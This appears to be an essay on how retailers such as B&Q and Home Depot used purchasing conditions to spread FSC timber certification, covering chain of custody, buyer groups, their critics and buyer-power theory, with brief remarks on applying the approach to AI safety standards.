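# Governance through purchasing: how retailers and other buyers made sustainability certification a condition of sale, and whether AI buyers could do the same for safety standards

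## Certification schemes and the idea of governing through purchasing

Certification is a written statement by an independent auditor that a producer or organisation meets a published standard. Buyers use it to learn things they cannot see in the product, such as how loggers treated the forest that a plank came from. Bass (1998), in *Forest Certification*, traces the practice to the French wine trade and dates its first use in forests to 1989, when many people in North America and Europe were calling for a complete boycott of tropical timber. During the 1990s, large retailers began to ask their timber suppliers for certificates. No law required the retailers to ask or the suppliers to comply, but some producers could not sell to those retailers without a certificate. Governance through purchasing means using buyers' conditions to do what people usually expect regulation to do. Companies and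 governments now buy AI systems on a large scale, which raises the question of whether their conditions could give AI safety standards similar force.

Governments failed to agree a binding global forest convention at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992. According to *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?* (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007), this failure led many leading environmental groups to turn to the customers of wood products instead. Customers could reward a producer with access to their shelves or a better price, or punish it with a boycott, without a treaty. In 1993 environmental groups, businesses and community organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which became the model for certification in several other industries.

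### The parts of a scheme

*Assessing forest certification schemes* (Nussbaum, Jennings and Garforth, 2002), a guide for people choosing between schemes, describes three basic parts of a scheme: a standard, a process for certifying compliance with it, and accreditation, or "certifying the certifiers". A scheme that labels goods also needs a way to trace material and rules about what a label may claim.

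Forest standards are hard to write. Nussbaum and colleagues contrast the task with writing a standard for motorcycle helmets. Engineers can measure how strong a helmet must be, and the answer is the same in every country. Foresters know much less about how a forest responds to logging, forests differ enormously from place to place, and some aims are incompatible, such as felling a stand of trees and leaving it pristine. The people writing a forest standard therefore have to use judgement, so its content depends a good deal on who takes part. FSC divides its members into economic, environmental and social chambers with equal voting weight. Its main rival, the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), is an umbrella body for national forest schemes.

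A certification scheme that promises independent proof needs a third-party auditor, called a certification body. Firms also commonly audit themselves (a first-party audit) or their suppliers (a second-party audit), which is useful but not independent. Awkwardly, the forest enterprise normally pays for its own certification, as Bass notes. The main safeguard is accreditation, in which an outside organisation examines the certifiers' skills, procedures and impartiality. For FSC that organisation is Assurance Services International, which, according to Designing Buildings' *Forest certification*, checks certification bodies through a mix of field and office audits.

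### From an audited forest to a shop

For a spruce plank, certification usually begins when the forest manager invites a certifier for a preliminary visit to find out how far the forest falls short of the standard. At the formal audit later, the certifier's team, which may include an ecologist, a forester and a sociologist, reads the management plans and records, then goes into the forest to see whether the work matches them. Other specialists review the team's assessment. A successful manager receives a certificate for a limited period, sometimes with a schedule of corrections, and the certifier returns for regular checks.

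Once a log is sold, a different kind of certificate matters. Chain of custody is the audited record that follows certified material through each firm from the forest to the final seller. Under FSC's *Chain of Custody Certification* (2021), every firm that takes legal ownership of the wood and sells it on with an FSC claim needs its own certificate, including the sawmill. The mill's staff check that the delivery matches the paperwork, that the documents carry an FSC claim and the supplier's certificate code, and that FSC's database shows the certificate is still valid and covers the product. Where certified logs might get mixed up with others, staff stack them separately, saw them at different times or mark them. They also record how much wood goes into the saw and how much comes out. If about half of a log normally ends up as boards, a mill that bought 1,000 cubic metres of certified logs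 and sold 800 cubic metres of certified boards would have to explain the extra 300 or so.

Hauliers and warehouses do not need a certificate to carry or store the boards, because they do not own them. A wholesaler who buys the boards needs one to pass on the FSC claim. Without it, the chain of custody is broken and nobody further along may sell the wood as FSC-certified, even though the wood itself has not changed. If the wholesaler is certified, and a certified planing mill then finishes and labels the plank, the shop can sell it without a chain-of-custody certificate. The shop needs a licence from FSC only if it wants to use the FSC name in its promotion. The retailer, whose demand led the suppliers to get certified, therefore has the least paperwork of anyone who owns the wood.

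FSC labels differ in the materials they allow. "FSC 100%" allows only material that already carries the same claim. "FSC Mix" also allows recycled material and controlled material, which includes uncertified wood that a firm has sourced under a separate FSC standard. A plank labelled "FSC Mix" may therefore contain wood from uncertified forests.

Auditors mostly check one company's books at a time, which is probably the weakest point of the design. To compare that company's sales with its customers' purchases, the certification body or Assurance Services International has to request samples of transaction data. They can also request wood samples to test. FSC's *Chain of Custody Certification* (2026), a May 2026 draft of the next version, would require firms that produce or trade material FSC classes as high-risk to use a transaction-tracing system. Using one would stay voluntary for other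 firms.

### Performance standards and management-system standards

FSC certifies forests against a performance standard, which sets results the producer must achieve or practices it must follow. For example, the FSC principles that Bass reprinted in 1998 forbade managers to replace primary forest with plantations. A management-system standard sets how an organisation must plan, document and review its work, but not what results it must achieve. The best-known environmental example is ISO 14001, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies.

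Nussbaum and colleagues conclude that two companies certified against the same system standard can achieve very different results in the forest, which is why schemes do not normally attach a product label to this type of standard. Under ISO 14001, a system standard, two logging companies could both be certified if each wrote an environmental policy, obeyed the law, set targets, trained its staff, audited itself and corrected the problems it found. Yet one might aim to keep machines well away from every stream, while the other aimed only for a small buffer beyond the legal minimum.

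Management-system standards have the advantage of fitting any type of organisation without adaptation and giving credit to companies that are still improving, whereas FSC in the 1990s offered no lead-in time. Bass also reports complaints from forest managers that FSC's certifiers did not understand the local ecology. Large forestry businesses liked the ISO approach partly for these reasons, while environmental groups and the retailers who promoted green products wanted fixed performance requirements. The two types can work together, and FSC's own standard includes some system elements, such as management planning and monitoring. But Nussbaum and colleagues insist that neither can substitute for the other, as happens when a buyer accepts a management certificate as proof of good forestry.

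Under the April 2026 edition of ISO 14001, an organisation still chooses its own environmental objectives, though it may have to produce better evidence of progress than before. ISO presents the new edition as a shift in focus from process to measurable outcomes, but according to its scope clause, *Environmental management systems* (2026) "does not state specific environmental performance criteria".

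The difference matters again for AI, because ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard published in 2023 for organisations that develop, provide or use AI, is a management-system standard. A buyer can learn from a certificate that a developer has a system for managing its AI work, but not whether a particular model passed a particular safety test.

### Non-state market-driven governance

In *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance* (2002), the political scientist Benjamin Cashore set out a theory of schemes like FSC, which he called non-state market-driven (NSMD) governance. Bernstein and Cashore revised the idea in *Can non-state global governance be legitimate?* (2007) and gave it five features. These describe an ideal type, which real schemes match to varying degrees.

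| Feature | What it means for timber | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| No use of state authority | No government orders producers to follow the rules | A forestry law |
| Institutionalised rule-making | A standing body, open to many interests, revises the rules over time | A company's own code |
| Authority from the market | Firms and consumers along the supply chain decide whether to require certificates | Principles of good forestry that no buyer asks for |
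| A social or environmental aim | The rules address harm that firms otherwise have little incentive to prevent | Accounting standards, which firms have their own economic reasons to follow |
| Verified compliance | Someone checks, and failure has consequences | A voluntary pledge without audit |

A retailer's private code for its suppliers comes closest to the definition without meeting it. The code has purchasing power behind it, and the retailer may send inspectors. But one company writes the code and can drop it the following year, and neither suppliers nor campaigners have a vote. Bernstein and Cashore exclude most traditional ecolabels, such as the Nordic Swan, on similar grounds, because these labels rest on a static measure of environmental quality. They also point out that self-regulation usually stays discretionary even for the firms that sign up. In an NSMD scheme, only the decision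 to join is voluntary, and a member that breaks the rules can lose its certificate.

States still play a role in certification. Some government agencies have paid for schemes, and Cashore (2015), in *How to Design Effective Non-State Certification Systems to Harness Markets*, observes that officials may promote certification when they cannot get the legislation they would prefer. The test in Levin, Cashore and Koppell (2009), in *Can Non-State Certification Systems Bolster State-Centered Efforts to Promote Sustainable Development*, is only that the state must not use its sovereign authority to require adherence directly. By that test, a ministry acts as a customer when it buys only certified timber for its own buildings, but it would be making law if it banned the sale of uncertified timber.

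By working without the state and aiming their rules at firms, the founders of these schemes avoided the disputes over national sovereignty that often halt talks between governments. But without the state, a scheme starts with no authority and has to earn it, in what Bernstein and Cashore describe as a three-phase process.

### Price premiums and market access

Buyers can exert authority over producers in two ways. They can pay a price premium, which is an extra sum for certified goods, or set a market-access requirement, which is a condition a seller must meet before the buyer will consider the goods at all. Bass, who was watching the first British and Dutch buyers, wrote in 1998 that their demand was creating no "green premium" and that the issue was market access.

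Requiring certification gives suppliers a stronger incentive than offering a premium for it, because a premium has to exceed the cost of certification on its own, while a requirement puts the whole profit on the sale at stake. Suppose that a sawmill sells a retail chain 10,000 cubic metres of wood a year at a profit of €20 per cubic metre, and that certification would cost the mill €50,000 a year. If the chain offers a premium of €2 per cubic metre, certification brings in only €20,000, so the mill declines and keeps its customer. If the chain refuses uncertified wood, the mill stands to lose €200,000 of profit, so it pays the €50,000.

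That reasoning assumes that the mill has no other buyer. If it could sell the same wood elsewhere without certification, at a profit of €18 per cubic metre, the chain's refusal would cost it only €20,000, and the threat of refusal would be no stronger an incentive than the premium was.

A buyer's requirement also favours the particular scheme it names. Nussbaum and colleagues warn that even a well-designed scheme won't give producers access to a market unless buyers there ask for it by name. The companies in the British buyer group that the conservation organisation WWF had set up backed FSC. According to Bass, none of them officially promoted ISO 14001, so an ISO certificate was of little use to a producer who wanted to sell to them.

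For a purchasing condition to change what happens in a forest, then, several things have to go right in turn:

1. Some buyers commit themselves to certified goods.
2. Those buyers matter enough to their suppliers that a refusal hurts.
3. The demand passes back through importers, traders and mills, most of whom never promised anything, to a forest manager who can act on it.
4. Somebody pays for the audits and for the change in practice.
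5. The scheme keeps the support of both firms and campaigners without lowering its standard to what everyone already does.
6. Uncertified goods do not simply find other buyers.
7. Certified producers manage their land differently from how they would have managed it anyway.

A bank or ministry that wanted to use its AI contracts in the same way would depend on much the same sequence, with an AI developer in place of the forest manager.

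## How protests and buyer groups committed retailers to certified timber

In 1991, after months of protests outside their shops, ten British companies promised to stop selling timber that did not come from well-managed forests. They included B&Q, the country's largest do-it-yourself (DIY) chain. FSC did not exist until two years later.

### The protests of 1991

Tropical timber became a consumer issue in Britain in the late 1980s. Murphy and Bendell (1999), in *Partners in Time?*, connect this with news from the Amazon, where a rancher had ordered the killing of Chico Mendes, a leader of the rubber tappers resisting the clearance of their forest. Some British customers began to associate mahogany with the murder of people like him.

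From the spring of 1991, local Rainforest Action Groups staged mock chainsaw massacres outside DIY and furniture shops. Protesters dressed as loggers, handed leaflets to customers and asked store managers to pledge to give up tropical timber. Local branches of Friends of the Earth then took up the idea and held more than 100 demonstrations on one November weekend, 25 to 30 of them at B&Q. Customers began writing to the companies and asking staff where the wood came from.

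B&Q could not answer the protesters because it did not know many of its timber sources. Alan Knight, the company's head of social responsibility, recalled this ten years later in a speech reported by the trade magazine TTJ. When B&Q traced the sources, it found that some were unsound and that many claims of sustainability were unfounded or impossible to prove. The protesters had therefore exposed a commercial problem as well as an environmental one, since a retailer that does not know where its wood comes from cannot credibly deny an accusation about it. Knight said the company vowed that deforestation "must never become a business problem for B&Q".

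By the autumn B&Q was promising to stop selling unsustainable timber from 1995, a date that WWF had proposed. This did not satisfy the protesters. In *B&Quit!*, a short piece for an activist newsletter, Rickman (1991) called the date "completely arbitrary" and complained that it gave B&Q an answer to its critics while letting it sell unsustainable timber for another four years. He guessed that WWF had halved the time allowed by the International Tropical Timber Organisation, an intergovernmental body with a target for 2000. That guess was probably wrong, because WWF had announced its date in 1989 and the timber organisation's members did not approve theirs until May 1991. But his main complaint applies to any pledge with a distant deadline, because the company gets relief from its critics when it signs and cannot be found in breach for years.

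### The 1995 Group

WWF was also impatient, though with governments more than with shops. Francis Sullivan, then the forest officer of its British branch, WWF-UK, told Murphy in an interview that waiting for governments to agree "could take forever". In December 1991 WWF-UK held a seminar called "Forests Are Your Business", after which ten companies committed themselves to the 1995 target and formed the 1995 Group. (WWF's own history, in WWF's *A Force for Nature* (2025), puts the number at 20.)

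Companies that joined promised that by 1995 they would buy and sell only wood and wood products from well-managed forests. Each company also had to give WWF-UK a written plan for reaching the target and report its progress every six months. The protests had focused on tropical timber, but the commitment covered all wood, including Scandinavian pine.

Nobody had settled what "well managed" meant. In WWF's *Celebrating 20 Years of Responsible Forestry and Trade*, a former employee of the supermarket chain Sainsbury's who had belonged to the group remembers its members asking, "How do you buy something that does not exist?" A supplier could describe almost any forest as well managed, and B&Q had already learned that such descriptions could mean very little. A retailer could have written its own definition, but the people protesting outside its shops would have had little reason to trust it.

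The members needed a published standard, and an independent body to check claims against it, before their deadline. FSC launched in 1993 after 18 months of preparation. The organisations that gave it money and practical help included WWF International and B&Q, which would rely on the scheme to keep its promise.

FSC might have appeared without the group, because environmental organisations wanted it anyway after the failure at Rio, but it is more doubtful that it would have grown. Bass, Thornber and colleagues (2001) judge in *Certification's impacts on forests, stakeholders and supply chains* that willing producers may not have succeeded without demand from organised groups of buyers.

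By the end of 1995 the group had 47 members, which accounted for about a quarter of British consumption of wood products. Many missed the target, but according to Murphy and Bendell, a significant number had bought some certified timber and could specify where most or all of their wood came from. In 1991 B&Q could not have said where most of its wood came from, but it had a database of its sources by 1993 and, by Knight's account, used only well-managed sources by 1995.

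The group then set a more precisely worded target for 2000 and became known as the 1995 Plus Group, or 95+ Group. Members would now buy wood only from certified forests, so outsiders could check compliance by looking for a certificate instead of arguing about forestry. But the members missed that target too, according to *Pandering to the loggers* (2011), a critique by Global Witness, which campaigns against abuses in the trade in natural resources. Part of the problem was supply. Bass and colleagues found that retailers were still struggling to get enough certified tropical hardwood in 2001.

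When the group celebrated its tenth anniversary that November, it had over 100 members, and Sullivan told the guests that 20 percent of the timber sold in Britain came from FSC-certified forests. Knight reported that 70 percent of B&Q's relevant stock was FSC-certified and another 20 percent was certified under the Finnish national standard. Sullivan singled out B&Q as one of the members that had shown real commitment, so its figures are probably not typical of the group.

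One of the guests, David Bills, ran the Forestry Commission, Britain's government forestry department. All 800,000 hectares of the public forest had been certified in 1999, under a national standard that the group had lobbied for. According to TTJ, Bills complained to the members that more than 70 percent of British timber was now certified but less than 10 percent of it reached the final user with the label. He asked them to "deliver your part of the bargain" by showing a preference for certified wood. WWF's next target was for 75 percent of all timber and paper consumed in Britain to come from certified sources by 2005.

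Companies missed their deadlines for ten years, but over the same period certified timber grew from nothing to a fifth of the British market. The deadlines seem to have worked more by giving each company's buyers a reason to keep asking suppliers for certificates than by being enforced.

### Home Depot and Lowe's

American campaigners concentrated on Home Depot, hoping that its competitors would follow if it changed its policy. Home Depot was the world's largest home improvement retailer and sold close to 10 percent of the world's lumber, according to BuildingGreen's *Home Depot Commits to Good Wood* (1999).

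The Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of protest case histories, dates the dispute from May 1997, when Home Depot told environmental groups that it had stopped buying redwood from old-growth (ancient) forests. The Rainforest Action Network, a US campaign group, wanted it to give up all old-growth wood and move faster. On 14 October 1998 the network and its allies opened a national campaign with demonstrations at 75 of the company's 713 stores. Three people in New York locked themselves to the merchandise. In Rohnert Park, California, protesters offered customers "rain forest tours" of the aisles and took over the intercom to announce where the old-growth products were. The protests continued into the following spring, when demonstrators at one store spent five hours chained to the shelves by their necks.

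Some of the pressure came from investors. Trillium Asset Management, an investment firm, and the As You Sow Foundation filed a shareholder resolution asking Home Depot to phase out old-growth wood. It received 11 percent support at the annual meeting in May 1999, according to Trillium's *Home Depot's Endangered Forest Policy* (2004). Home Depot replied that it did not want to commit to "arbitrary deadlines" and was worried about losing business to companies that still sold old-growth wood.

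Three months later, on 26 August 1999, the company's chief executive, Arthur Blank, used its 20th anniversary celebration to promise to "eliminate from our stores wood from endangered areas" by the end of 2002 and to "give preference to 'certified' wood". The 11 percent vote was too small to force him to do so. The demonstrations, the vote and more than 250,000 letters, calls and messages from the public all came within about a year, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. According to the database, the company also feared a consumer backlash and falling sales.

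Lowe's, the second-largest company in the business, followed on 8 August 2000. According to BuildingGreen's *Lowe's Releases Statement on Wood Purchasing Policies* (2000), it had consulted environmental groups at length, and it aimed to identify ancient forests and stop buying wood from them. Unlike Blank, it named a certification scheme: "FSC certification will be given preference over other certification systems."

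### "Only" and "preference"

The British and American retailers promised quite different things.

| Pledge | Wood the retailer ruled out | Promise about certificates |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 Group (1991, for 1995) | All wood from forests that were not well managed | None, as FSC did not yet exist |
| 95+ Group (for 2000) | All wood from uncertified forests | Only certified wood |
| Home Depot (1999, for the end of 2002) | Wood from "endangered areas", including certain lauan, redwood and cedar products | Preference for certified wood, with no scheme named |
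| Lowe's (2000) | Wood from ancient forests, once identified | Preference for FSC over other schemes |

Blank's pledge to prefer certified wood was much harder to break than a promise to buy only certified wood, which anyone could prove broken by finding one uncertified plank. Suppose a Home Depot buyer can get a sheet of certified plywood for $20 or an uncertified sheet of the same quality for $19. The pledge did not specify which to choose. The buyer could choose certified plywood only when it cost no more and still claim to be following the policy. Only figures for the company's total purchases could show whether the preference meant anything, and the pledge did not include a target share for certified wood.

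Blank's promise about endangered areas was firmer, because it excluded wood from those areas outright. But it depended on someone drawing the boundaries, and in 2004 Trillium reported that environmental groups had struggled for years to agree on definitions and maps. BuildingGreen called the whole commitment "major—if somewhat vague".

However vague the commitment was, it had effects. In a review five years later, Trillium credited Home Depot with tracing the species and origin of all the wood it sold, including the wood in brooms and hammers, and with cutting its purchases from Indonesia by more than 85 percent. Trillium also credited the company with brokering six months of talks in which Chilean logging companies agreed to stop logging native forests and to certify their plantations under FSC standards. Trillium had helped bring the original resolution and presumably wanted to show that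 it had worked, but it also reported that short supply and very limited demand from shoppers had held back sales of certified wood. Home Depot also seems to have missed its target date, as the Global Nonviolent Action Database records that in 2003 a little over 70 percent of its products were free of old-growth wood.

Most of the achievements Trillium listed concerned particular places that campaigners had identified as endangered, so they are better evidence for the exclusion than for the preference.

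### Why retailers committed themselves together

Home Depot's worry about its competitors helps explain why the British companies acted as a group. A chain that gives up uncertified wood alone may have to pay more for some products and do without others, while its competitors do neither. If two chains accept the same rule for the same date, neither can easily undercut the other by selling uncertified wood. The British group only partly protected its members, because companies outside it still handled about three quarters of the wood.

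Working together also saved money. An importer supplying ten chains could answer one set of questions about its forests instead of ten, and one certificate would satisfy every chain. No single retailer could have created a standard that its competitors, suppliers and critics all accepted.

Members also benefited from WWF's reputation. Murphy and Bendell write that the DIY trade saw WWF-UK as the solution to a growing business problem, and that its role in FSC helped reassure customers that the companies' claims were credible. A plan agreed with a well-known conservation organisation was far more useful to a retailer facing protests than its own assurances. WWF's involvement also made joining safer for cautious companies once the market leaders had joined.

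Enforcement was weak. WWF relied on members' own reports and set no fixed penalty for missing the deadline. It could threaten to remove a member, but each removal would have reduced the demand for certified wood that the group existed to create. Much therefore depended on each company's staff. Sullivan said success had "boiled down to the commitment of individuals" and the support they got from senior management, and that some companies with little commitment of their own had one employee determined to solve the problem.

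### Global Witness and the Global Forest and Trade Network

WWF set up similar buyer groups in other countries, and in 1999 it brought them together as the Global Forest and Trade Network (GFTN). Logging companies could join from 2002. By 2010 the network had 288 members with combined annual sales of $68 billion. Governments and aid agencies were its largest source of funds, and members paid fees averaging about $3,500 a year.

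Global Witness's critique, published in July 2011, argued that a company could join the network, benefit from the publicity of a partnership with WWF for up to five years, and then leave quietly without having done what it promised. Rickman had said something similar about B&Q twenty years earlier, but Global Witness could cite the network's rules. Members that traded in wood had five years to stop using "unwanted sources", a category that included illegally logged timber and timber that financed armed conflict. By then the network's rules were more lenient than American law, which had made it an offence in 2008 to import illegally sourced wood.

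Members reported their own progress, and the rules allowed inspections but did not require them. Global Witness found only the company's name on the network's website for 45 percent of the 277 members listed in June 2011. Between 2008 and April 2011, when the network averaged about 340 members, WWF ended the membership of 11 companies for missing their targets. Global Witness found only two occasions in 20 years when WWF had publicly named a company that had left.

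The best-documented British example is Jewson, a large chain of builders' merchants. Jewson joined the 95+ Group in 1998, soon after Friends of the Earth protested about its sales of Amazonian mahogany. In 2003 Greenpeace accused it of selling Indonesian plywood that was probably illegal. Jewson stopped buying from Indonesia but bought large volumes of plywood from Samling, a Malaysian logging company. In 2006 leaders of the Penan, an indigenous people in Sarawak, told Jewson in a letter that Samling's logging was polluting their water and destroying their fish. Jewson did not decide to stop buying Samling's timber from Sarawak until 2008, the year Malaysia's auditor-general published evidence of illegal logging in two of Samling's concessions. It ended the contract in September 2009, 11 years after joining the 95+ Group.

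WWF rejected much of this. It told Global Witness that a programme meant to improve companies step by step needs low entry requirements, because many traders know little about their supply chains when they join. George White, the head of the network, said in a public statement that members with a long way to go were "precisely the companies that should be in GFTN" and that WWF would remove any caught flouting the rules. WWF also said in the statement that members handled more than half of the FSC-certified material on the world market. It said its staff had repeatedly raised the problems with Jewson and that the case showed the network was having a positive effect.

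WWF also brought forward an independent evaluation that it had planned for 2012. According to WWF's summary, the reviewers found that Jewson had cleaned up its supply chain and that the network's staff had handled the case with adequate care. But they also found that the local office had knowingly not followed the network's rules in dealing with Ta Ann, a Malaysian company that was clearing rainforest in an area of Borneo that WWF was campaigning to protect. WWF broadly accepted the recommendations, which included reviewing the rules so that it could part with uncommitted companies.

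WWF reasonably argues that a network admitting only companies with clean supply chains would not clean up many supply chains. But easy entry makes it more important to enforce deadlines and publish figures that outsiders can check, and the network was weak on both. It removed 11 companies in a little over three years. Outsiders could not tell from the published information whether nearly all the other members were on course or WWF was reluctant to remove anybody. A 2010 study by the think tank Chatham House, quoted by Global Witness, found that almost 70 percent of production by the network's members in China still came from unknown sources, although some of those companies had belonged for five years.

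The evaluation did not really address Global Witness's main objection either, which was that the network's rules were too weak. In the case of the timber group Danzer, another of Global Witness's examples, the reviewers reported that the network had followed those rules.

### What the retailers require now

B&Q still has a rule of the "only" type. In *Responsibly sourced wood & paper*, it aimed that by 2025 all its wood and paper would be certified by FSC or PEFC, with full chain of custody, or come from a proven recycled source. This target is easier to meet than one for FSC alone because PEFC certification also counts. B&Q's parent company, Kingfisher, aimed for 100 percent responsibly sourced wood and paper by its 2025/26 financial year and reached 99.4 percent, up from 97.9 percent the year before. It missed its target by a smaller margin than the members of the 1995 Group missed theirs.

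Home Depot still promises only to "give preference" to certified wood in general, but it has stricter policies for some regions. Since 2018 it has refused wood from the Amazon basin, the Congo basin, Papua New Guinea and the Solomon Islands unless it is FSC-certified. Home Depot's *Living Our Values Report FY25* also sets a target for the company's main timber departments in the United States and Canada. By the end of 2026, they are to sell wood from ten more regions, including Borneo and the Russian Far East, only if it is certified or plantation-grown.

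It makes sense to be strict about these regions, where Home Depot considers the risk of deforestation greatest, but they supply little of what it sells. In a 2026 survey of its suppliers, 83 percent of its wood came from North America, where the general preference applies. That preference has had mixed results. According to Home Depot's *Sustainable Forestry Report* (2024), about 61.6 percent of the wood it bought in the 2022 financial year was certified under some scheme, but the company sold only 4.2 percent as FSC-certified.

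Home Depot produced those figures after its shareholders approved a proposal in 2022 asking it to assess its efforts against deforestation. The 1999 proposal had won only 11 percent of the vote. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, objected in *On Forests, Home Depot Fails to Meet the Moment* that the company had praised Canadian forest management while omitting the damage from industrial logging there. According to NRDC, Lowe's had gone beyond a preference for certified wood by committing to 100 percent certified or controlled wood by 2025.

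WWF replaced the GFTN in 2021 with a programme called Forests Forward. It had 26 partners in 2025, compared with the 800 members WWF counted across its buyer groups in 2001. The list of partners includes Lowe's and IKEA but not Home Depot or Kingfisher. Each partner works towards its own goals, which have deadlines and may concern the wood it buys, the forests it manages or the conservation projects it pays for.

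## Why large buyers can set terms for their suppliers

B&Q and Home Depot sold wood that other companies had grown and sawn, so they could keep their promises only by getting those companies to change. Whether suppliers agree to such a request depends mostly on how much they need the buyer and how easily the buyer can do without them.

### Buyer-driven and producer-driven chains

In *The Organization of Buyer-Driven Global Commodity Chains* (1994), the sociologist Gary Gereffi distinguished two kinds of supply chain by their lead firm, the company that sets the terms on which the others take part. In a producer-driven chain, the lead firm is the manufacturer of the final product, such as a car or aircraft maker. In a buyer-driven chain, it is a retailer or a brand, which may own no factories. Clothes, shoes and toys usually reach shops through buyer-driven chains.

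*Commodity Chains and Economic Development* quotes Gereffi as saying that lead firms that are producers profit from scale, volume and technological advances, while those that are buyers profit from combining design, marketing and finance. Many factories can sew a shirt, but few companies can market it to millions of customers, so the factories compete for the retailer's order.

The DIY timber trade was buyer-driven too. In a 2001 study for the research institute IIED, Bass and colleagues put B&Q's trade in wood products at over 3 million cubic metres a year. Many certified producers sold only thousands of cubic metres, or at best tens of thousands. The big British DIY chains used their size to refuse to pay extra for certified wood.

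Suppliers sometimes have the upper hand. In personal computers, Intel and Microsoft supplied parts that nearly everyone else had to design around, and no computer maker was large enough to dictate to them. (Buyers of AI may face suppliers of this kind.)

### Five forms of governance

Two buyer-driven chains can still work very differently. One retailer may simply place an order, while another sends inspectors into the fields. Gereffi, Humphrey and Sturgeon (2003), in *The Governance of Global Value Chains*, a paper published in 2005, explain the difference with three variables:

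- how complex the transaction is, meaning how much the buyer has to tell the supplier about the product and how to make it
- how far the two sides can codify that information, for example in a written specification
- how capable the suppliers are of meeting the requirements

If each variable is either high or low, there are eight combinations. Five of them produce a recognisable form of governance.

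| Form | Complexity | Ability to codify | Supplier capability | How the firms deal with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Low | High | High | They trade on price, and either can switch cheaply |
| Modular | High | High | High | The supplier works to a detailed specification, and switching stays cheap |
| Relational | High | Low | High | They work out the details together and come to depend on each other |
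| Captive | High | High | Low | The buyer instructs and monitors a small supplier that cannot easily leave |
| Hierarchy | High | Low | Low | The lead firm makes the product itself |

Two of the other combinations are unlikely because a simple requirement is rarely hard to write down. In the last one, the requirement is simple and clear but the supplier cannot meet it, so the buyer excludes the supplier from the chain.

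The fresh vegetable trade between Kenya and Britain shows that the way buyers govern their suppliers can change when their requirements do. Until the mid-1980s, Kenyan traders bought vegetables at farms and wholesale markets and exported them to wholesale markets in Britain. British supermarkets then began to compete on quality and variety, while the rules on pesticide residues became stricter. The supermarkets moved to renewable annual contracts, inspected suppliers before accepting them and made spot checks at every stage back to the field. As the requirements increased, leading Kenyan exporters grew more vegetables on their own farms and bought less from smallholders and contract farmers.

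### What a certificate does for the buyer

A DIY chain that wanted timber from well-managed forests in 1991 had a harder problem than the supermarkets, because it could not test a plank to find out how the forest was managed or write down exactly what it wanted. The 2005 theory implies that a buyer with a requirement so complex and hard to codify must either work closely with each forest manager or own the forest. Neither was practical for a retailer whose importers bought from many manufacturers in several countries.

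A certificate reduces a sustainability requirement to a line in a purchase order. The retailer asks for FSC-certified pine and checks the supplier's certificate code. Its staff don't need to know how far a logging machine should keep from a stream, because the standard's writers and the auditors handle those details. Gereffi and colleagues mention environmental certification as one way that standards simplify what firms have to tell each other.

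In the theory's terms, certification moves the trade towards the modular form, in which both sides can change partners easily. This lets the retailer consider suppliers it has never dealt with. In 1996, South Africa was not on the supply list of Homebase, another British DIY chain. By 2000 it provided about 10 percent of the chain's wood, including almost all its pine doors, and Homebase's environmental manager credited much of this to early FSC certification. But the supplier also gains some freedom, because it can show the same certificate to any other buyer who accepts the scheme. A retailer's private code would tie it more closely to that retailer.

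### What makes a buyer strong

In *Regulation and Economic Globalization* (2010), Gereffi and Frederick Mayer offered six hypotheses about private governance, meaning rules that companies and campaigners enforce instead of governments. They expected it to work best where:

- large lead firms have leverage over smaller suppliers
- the product or company has a well-known brand
- campaigners can easily mobilise people
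- the rules suit the companies' commercial interests

In the other two hypotheses, Mayer and Gereffi predicted that public regulation would strengthen in the large emerging economies as production concentrated there, and that it would reinforce private rules instead of replacing them. They supported all six hypotheses with examples but did not test them systematically.

Large buyers can set terms partly because there are few of them. *Why the World Suddenly Cares About Global Supply Chains* (Gereffi and Lee, 2012) reproduces figures for the food trade in seven West European countries, where more than 25,000 suppliers sold to over 30,000 supermarkets through only 85 buying desks. A supplier that lost one desk's business had at most 84 others to try, and fewer in practice because many were in other countries.

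The European Commission's *Affaire n° COMP/M. 1684* (2000), on the merger of the supermarket groups Carrefour and Promodès, gives figures for France, where seven groups, counting the merged company as one, made more than 95 percent of grocery sales. The Commission asked suppliers what share of their turnover a customer would have to represent before losing it threatened their survival. The average answer was 22 percent, though for some products there were too few replies to be representative. Most suppliers also could not replace a lost retail customer quickly, because selling to other customers, such as restaurants, might require different packaging, machinery and delivery arrangements.

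A buyer with far less than 22 percent of the market may still cause concern. In 2000, Britain's Competition Commission found that some large supermarkets had enough buyer power for 30 of their practices to harm suppliers' competitiveness, Just Food reported. The government then sought a code of practice from every supermarket with at least 8 percent of the market, according to Hansard (2001).

Home Depot's share of the timber trade was roughly that size. *Home Depot to sell SmartWood products* (A'Dair 1999), an article for a Californian newspaper, reported that Blank put it at "less than 10 percent of the lumber in the world", which gives only an upper limit. Home Depot later said, in a text reproduced in CommonShare's *The Home Depot*, that it sold less than 1 percent of all wood cut worldwide, but the worldwide total presumably includes firewood and wood for paper.

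Home Depot's leverage over a particular sawmill depends on the share of the mill's output it buys, and we can infer little about that from either percentage. A retailer with 5 percent of the world market might buy half of one mill's boards and none of another's. Mayer and Gereffi cite Richard Locke, who studied the clothing industry and warned that even a famous brand often accounts for only a small fraction of a supplier's business. They conclude that many of the best-known successes involved very large lead firms whose suppliers were more or less captive.

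A consumer brand gives a buyer a reason to use its power over suppliers, although, unlike market share, it does not make them more dependent on the buyer. The grain traders ADM and Cargill have enormous leverage over their suppliers but almost no brand identity with consumers, so campaigners have little to attack. Home Depot had shops where campaigners could protest, and Herrera counts more than 600 demonstrations at them in *RAN30*, a history of the Rainforest Action Network's campaigns. Six other American chains followed Home Depot in promising to give up old-growth wood, which suggests that a campaign against one brand can also influence companies that campaigners have not yet targeted.

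Leverage also depends on whether the buyer can replace its suppliers. In 1998 Homebase moved a £7 million contract for planed timber from Finland to Sweden, because Swedish suppliers had certified wood and the Finns showed no interest in FSC. Finland's share of Homebase's supply fell from 15 percent to 4 percent. Almost all of what remained was wall coverings, where Homebase had less leverage because it could not find a suitable certified source.

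Small buyers with unusual needs find it harder to set terms. Railtrack, the company that owned Britain's railway lines, belonged to the WWF buyer group from the start but needed only about 8,000 cubic metres of wood a year for sleepers. IIED reports that the contractors who bought the sleepers did not take Railtrack's aim of using certified wood very seriously at first. Railtrack got its first certified sleepers in 2000, after setting a firm deadline, searching for producers itself and testing new species. Some of its hardwood sleepers cost up to 30 percent more than before.

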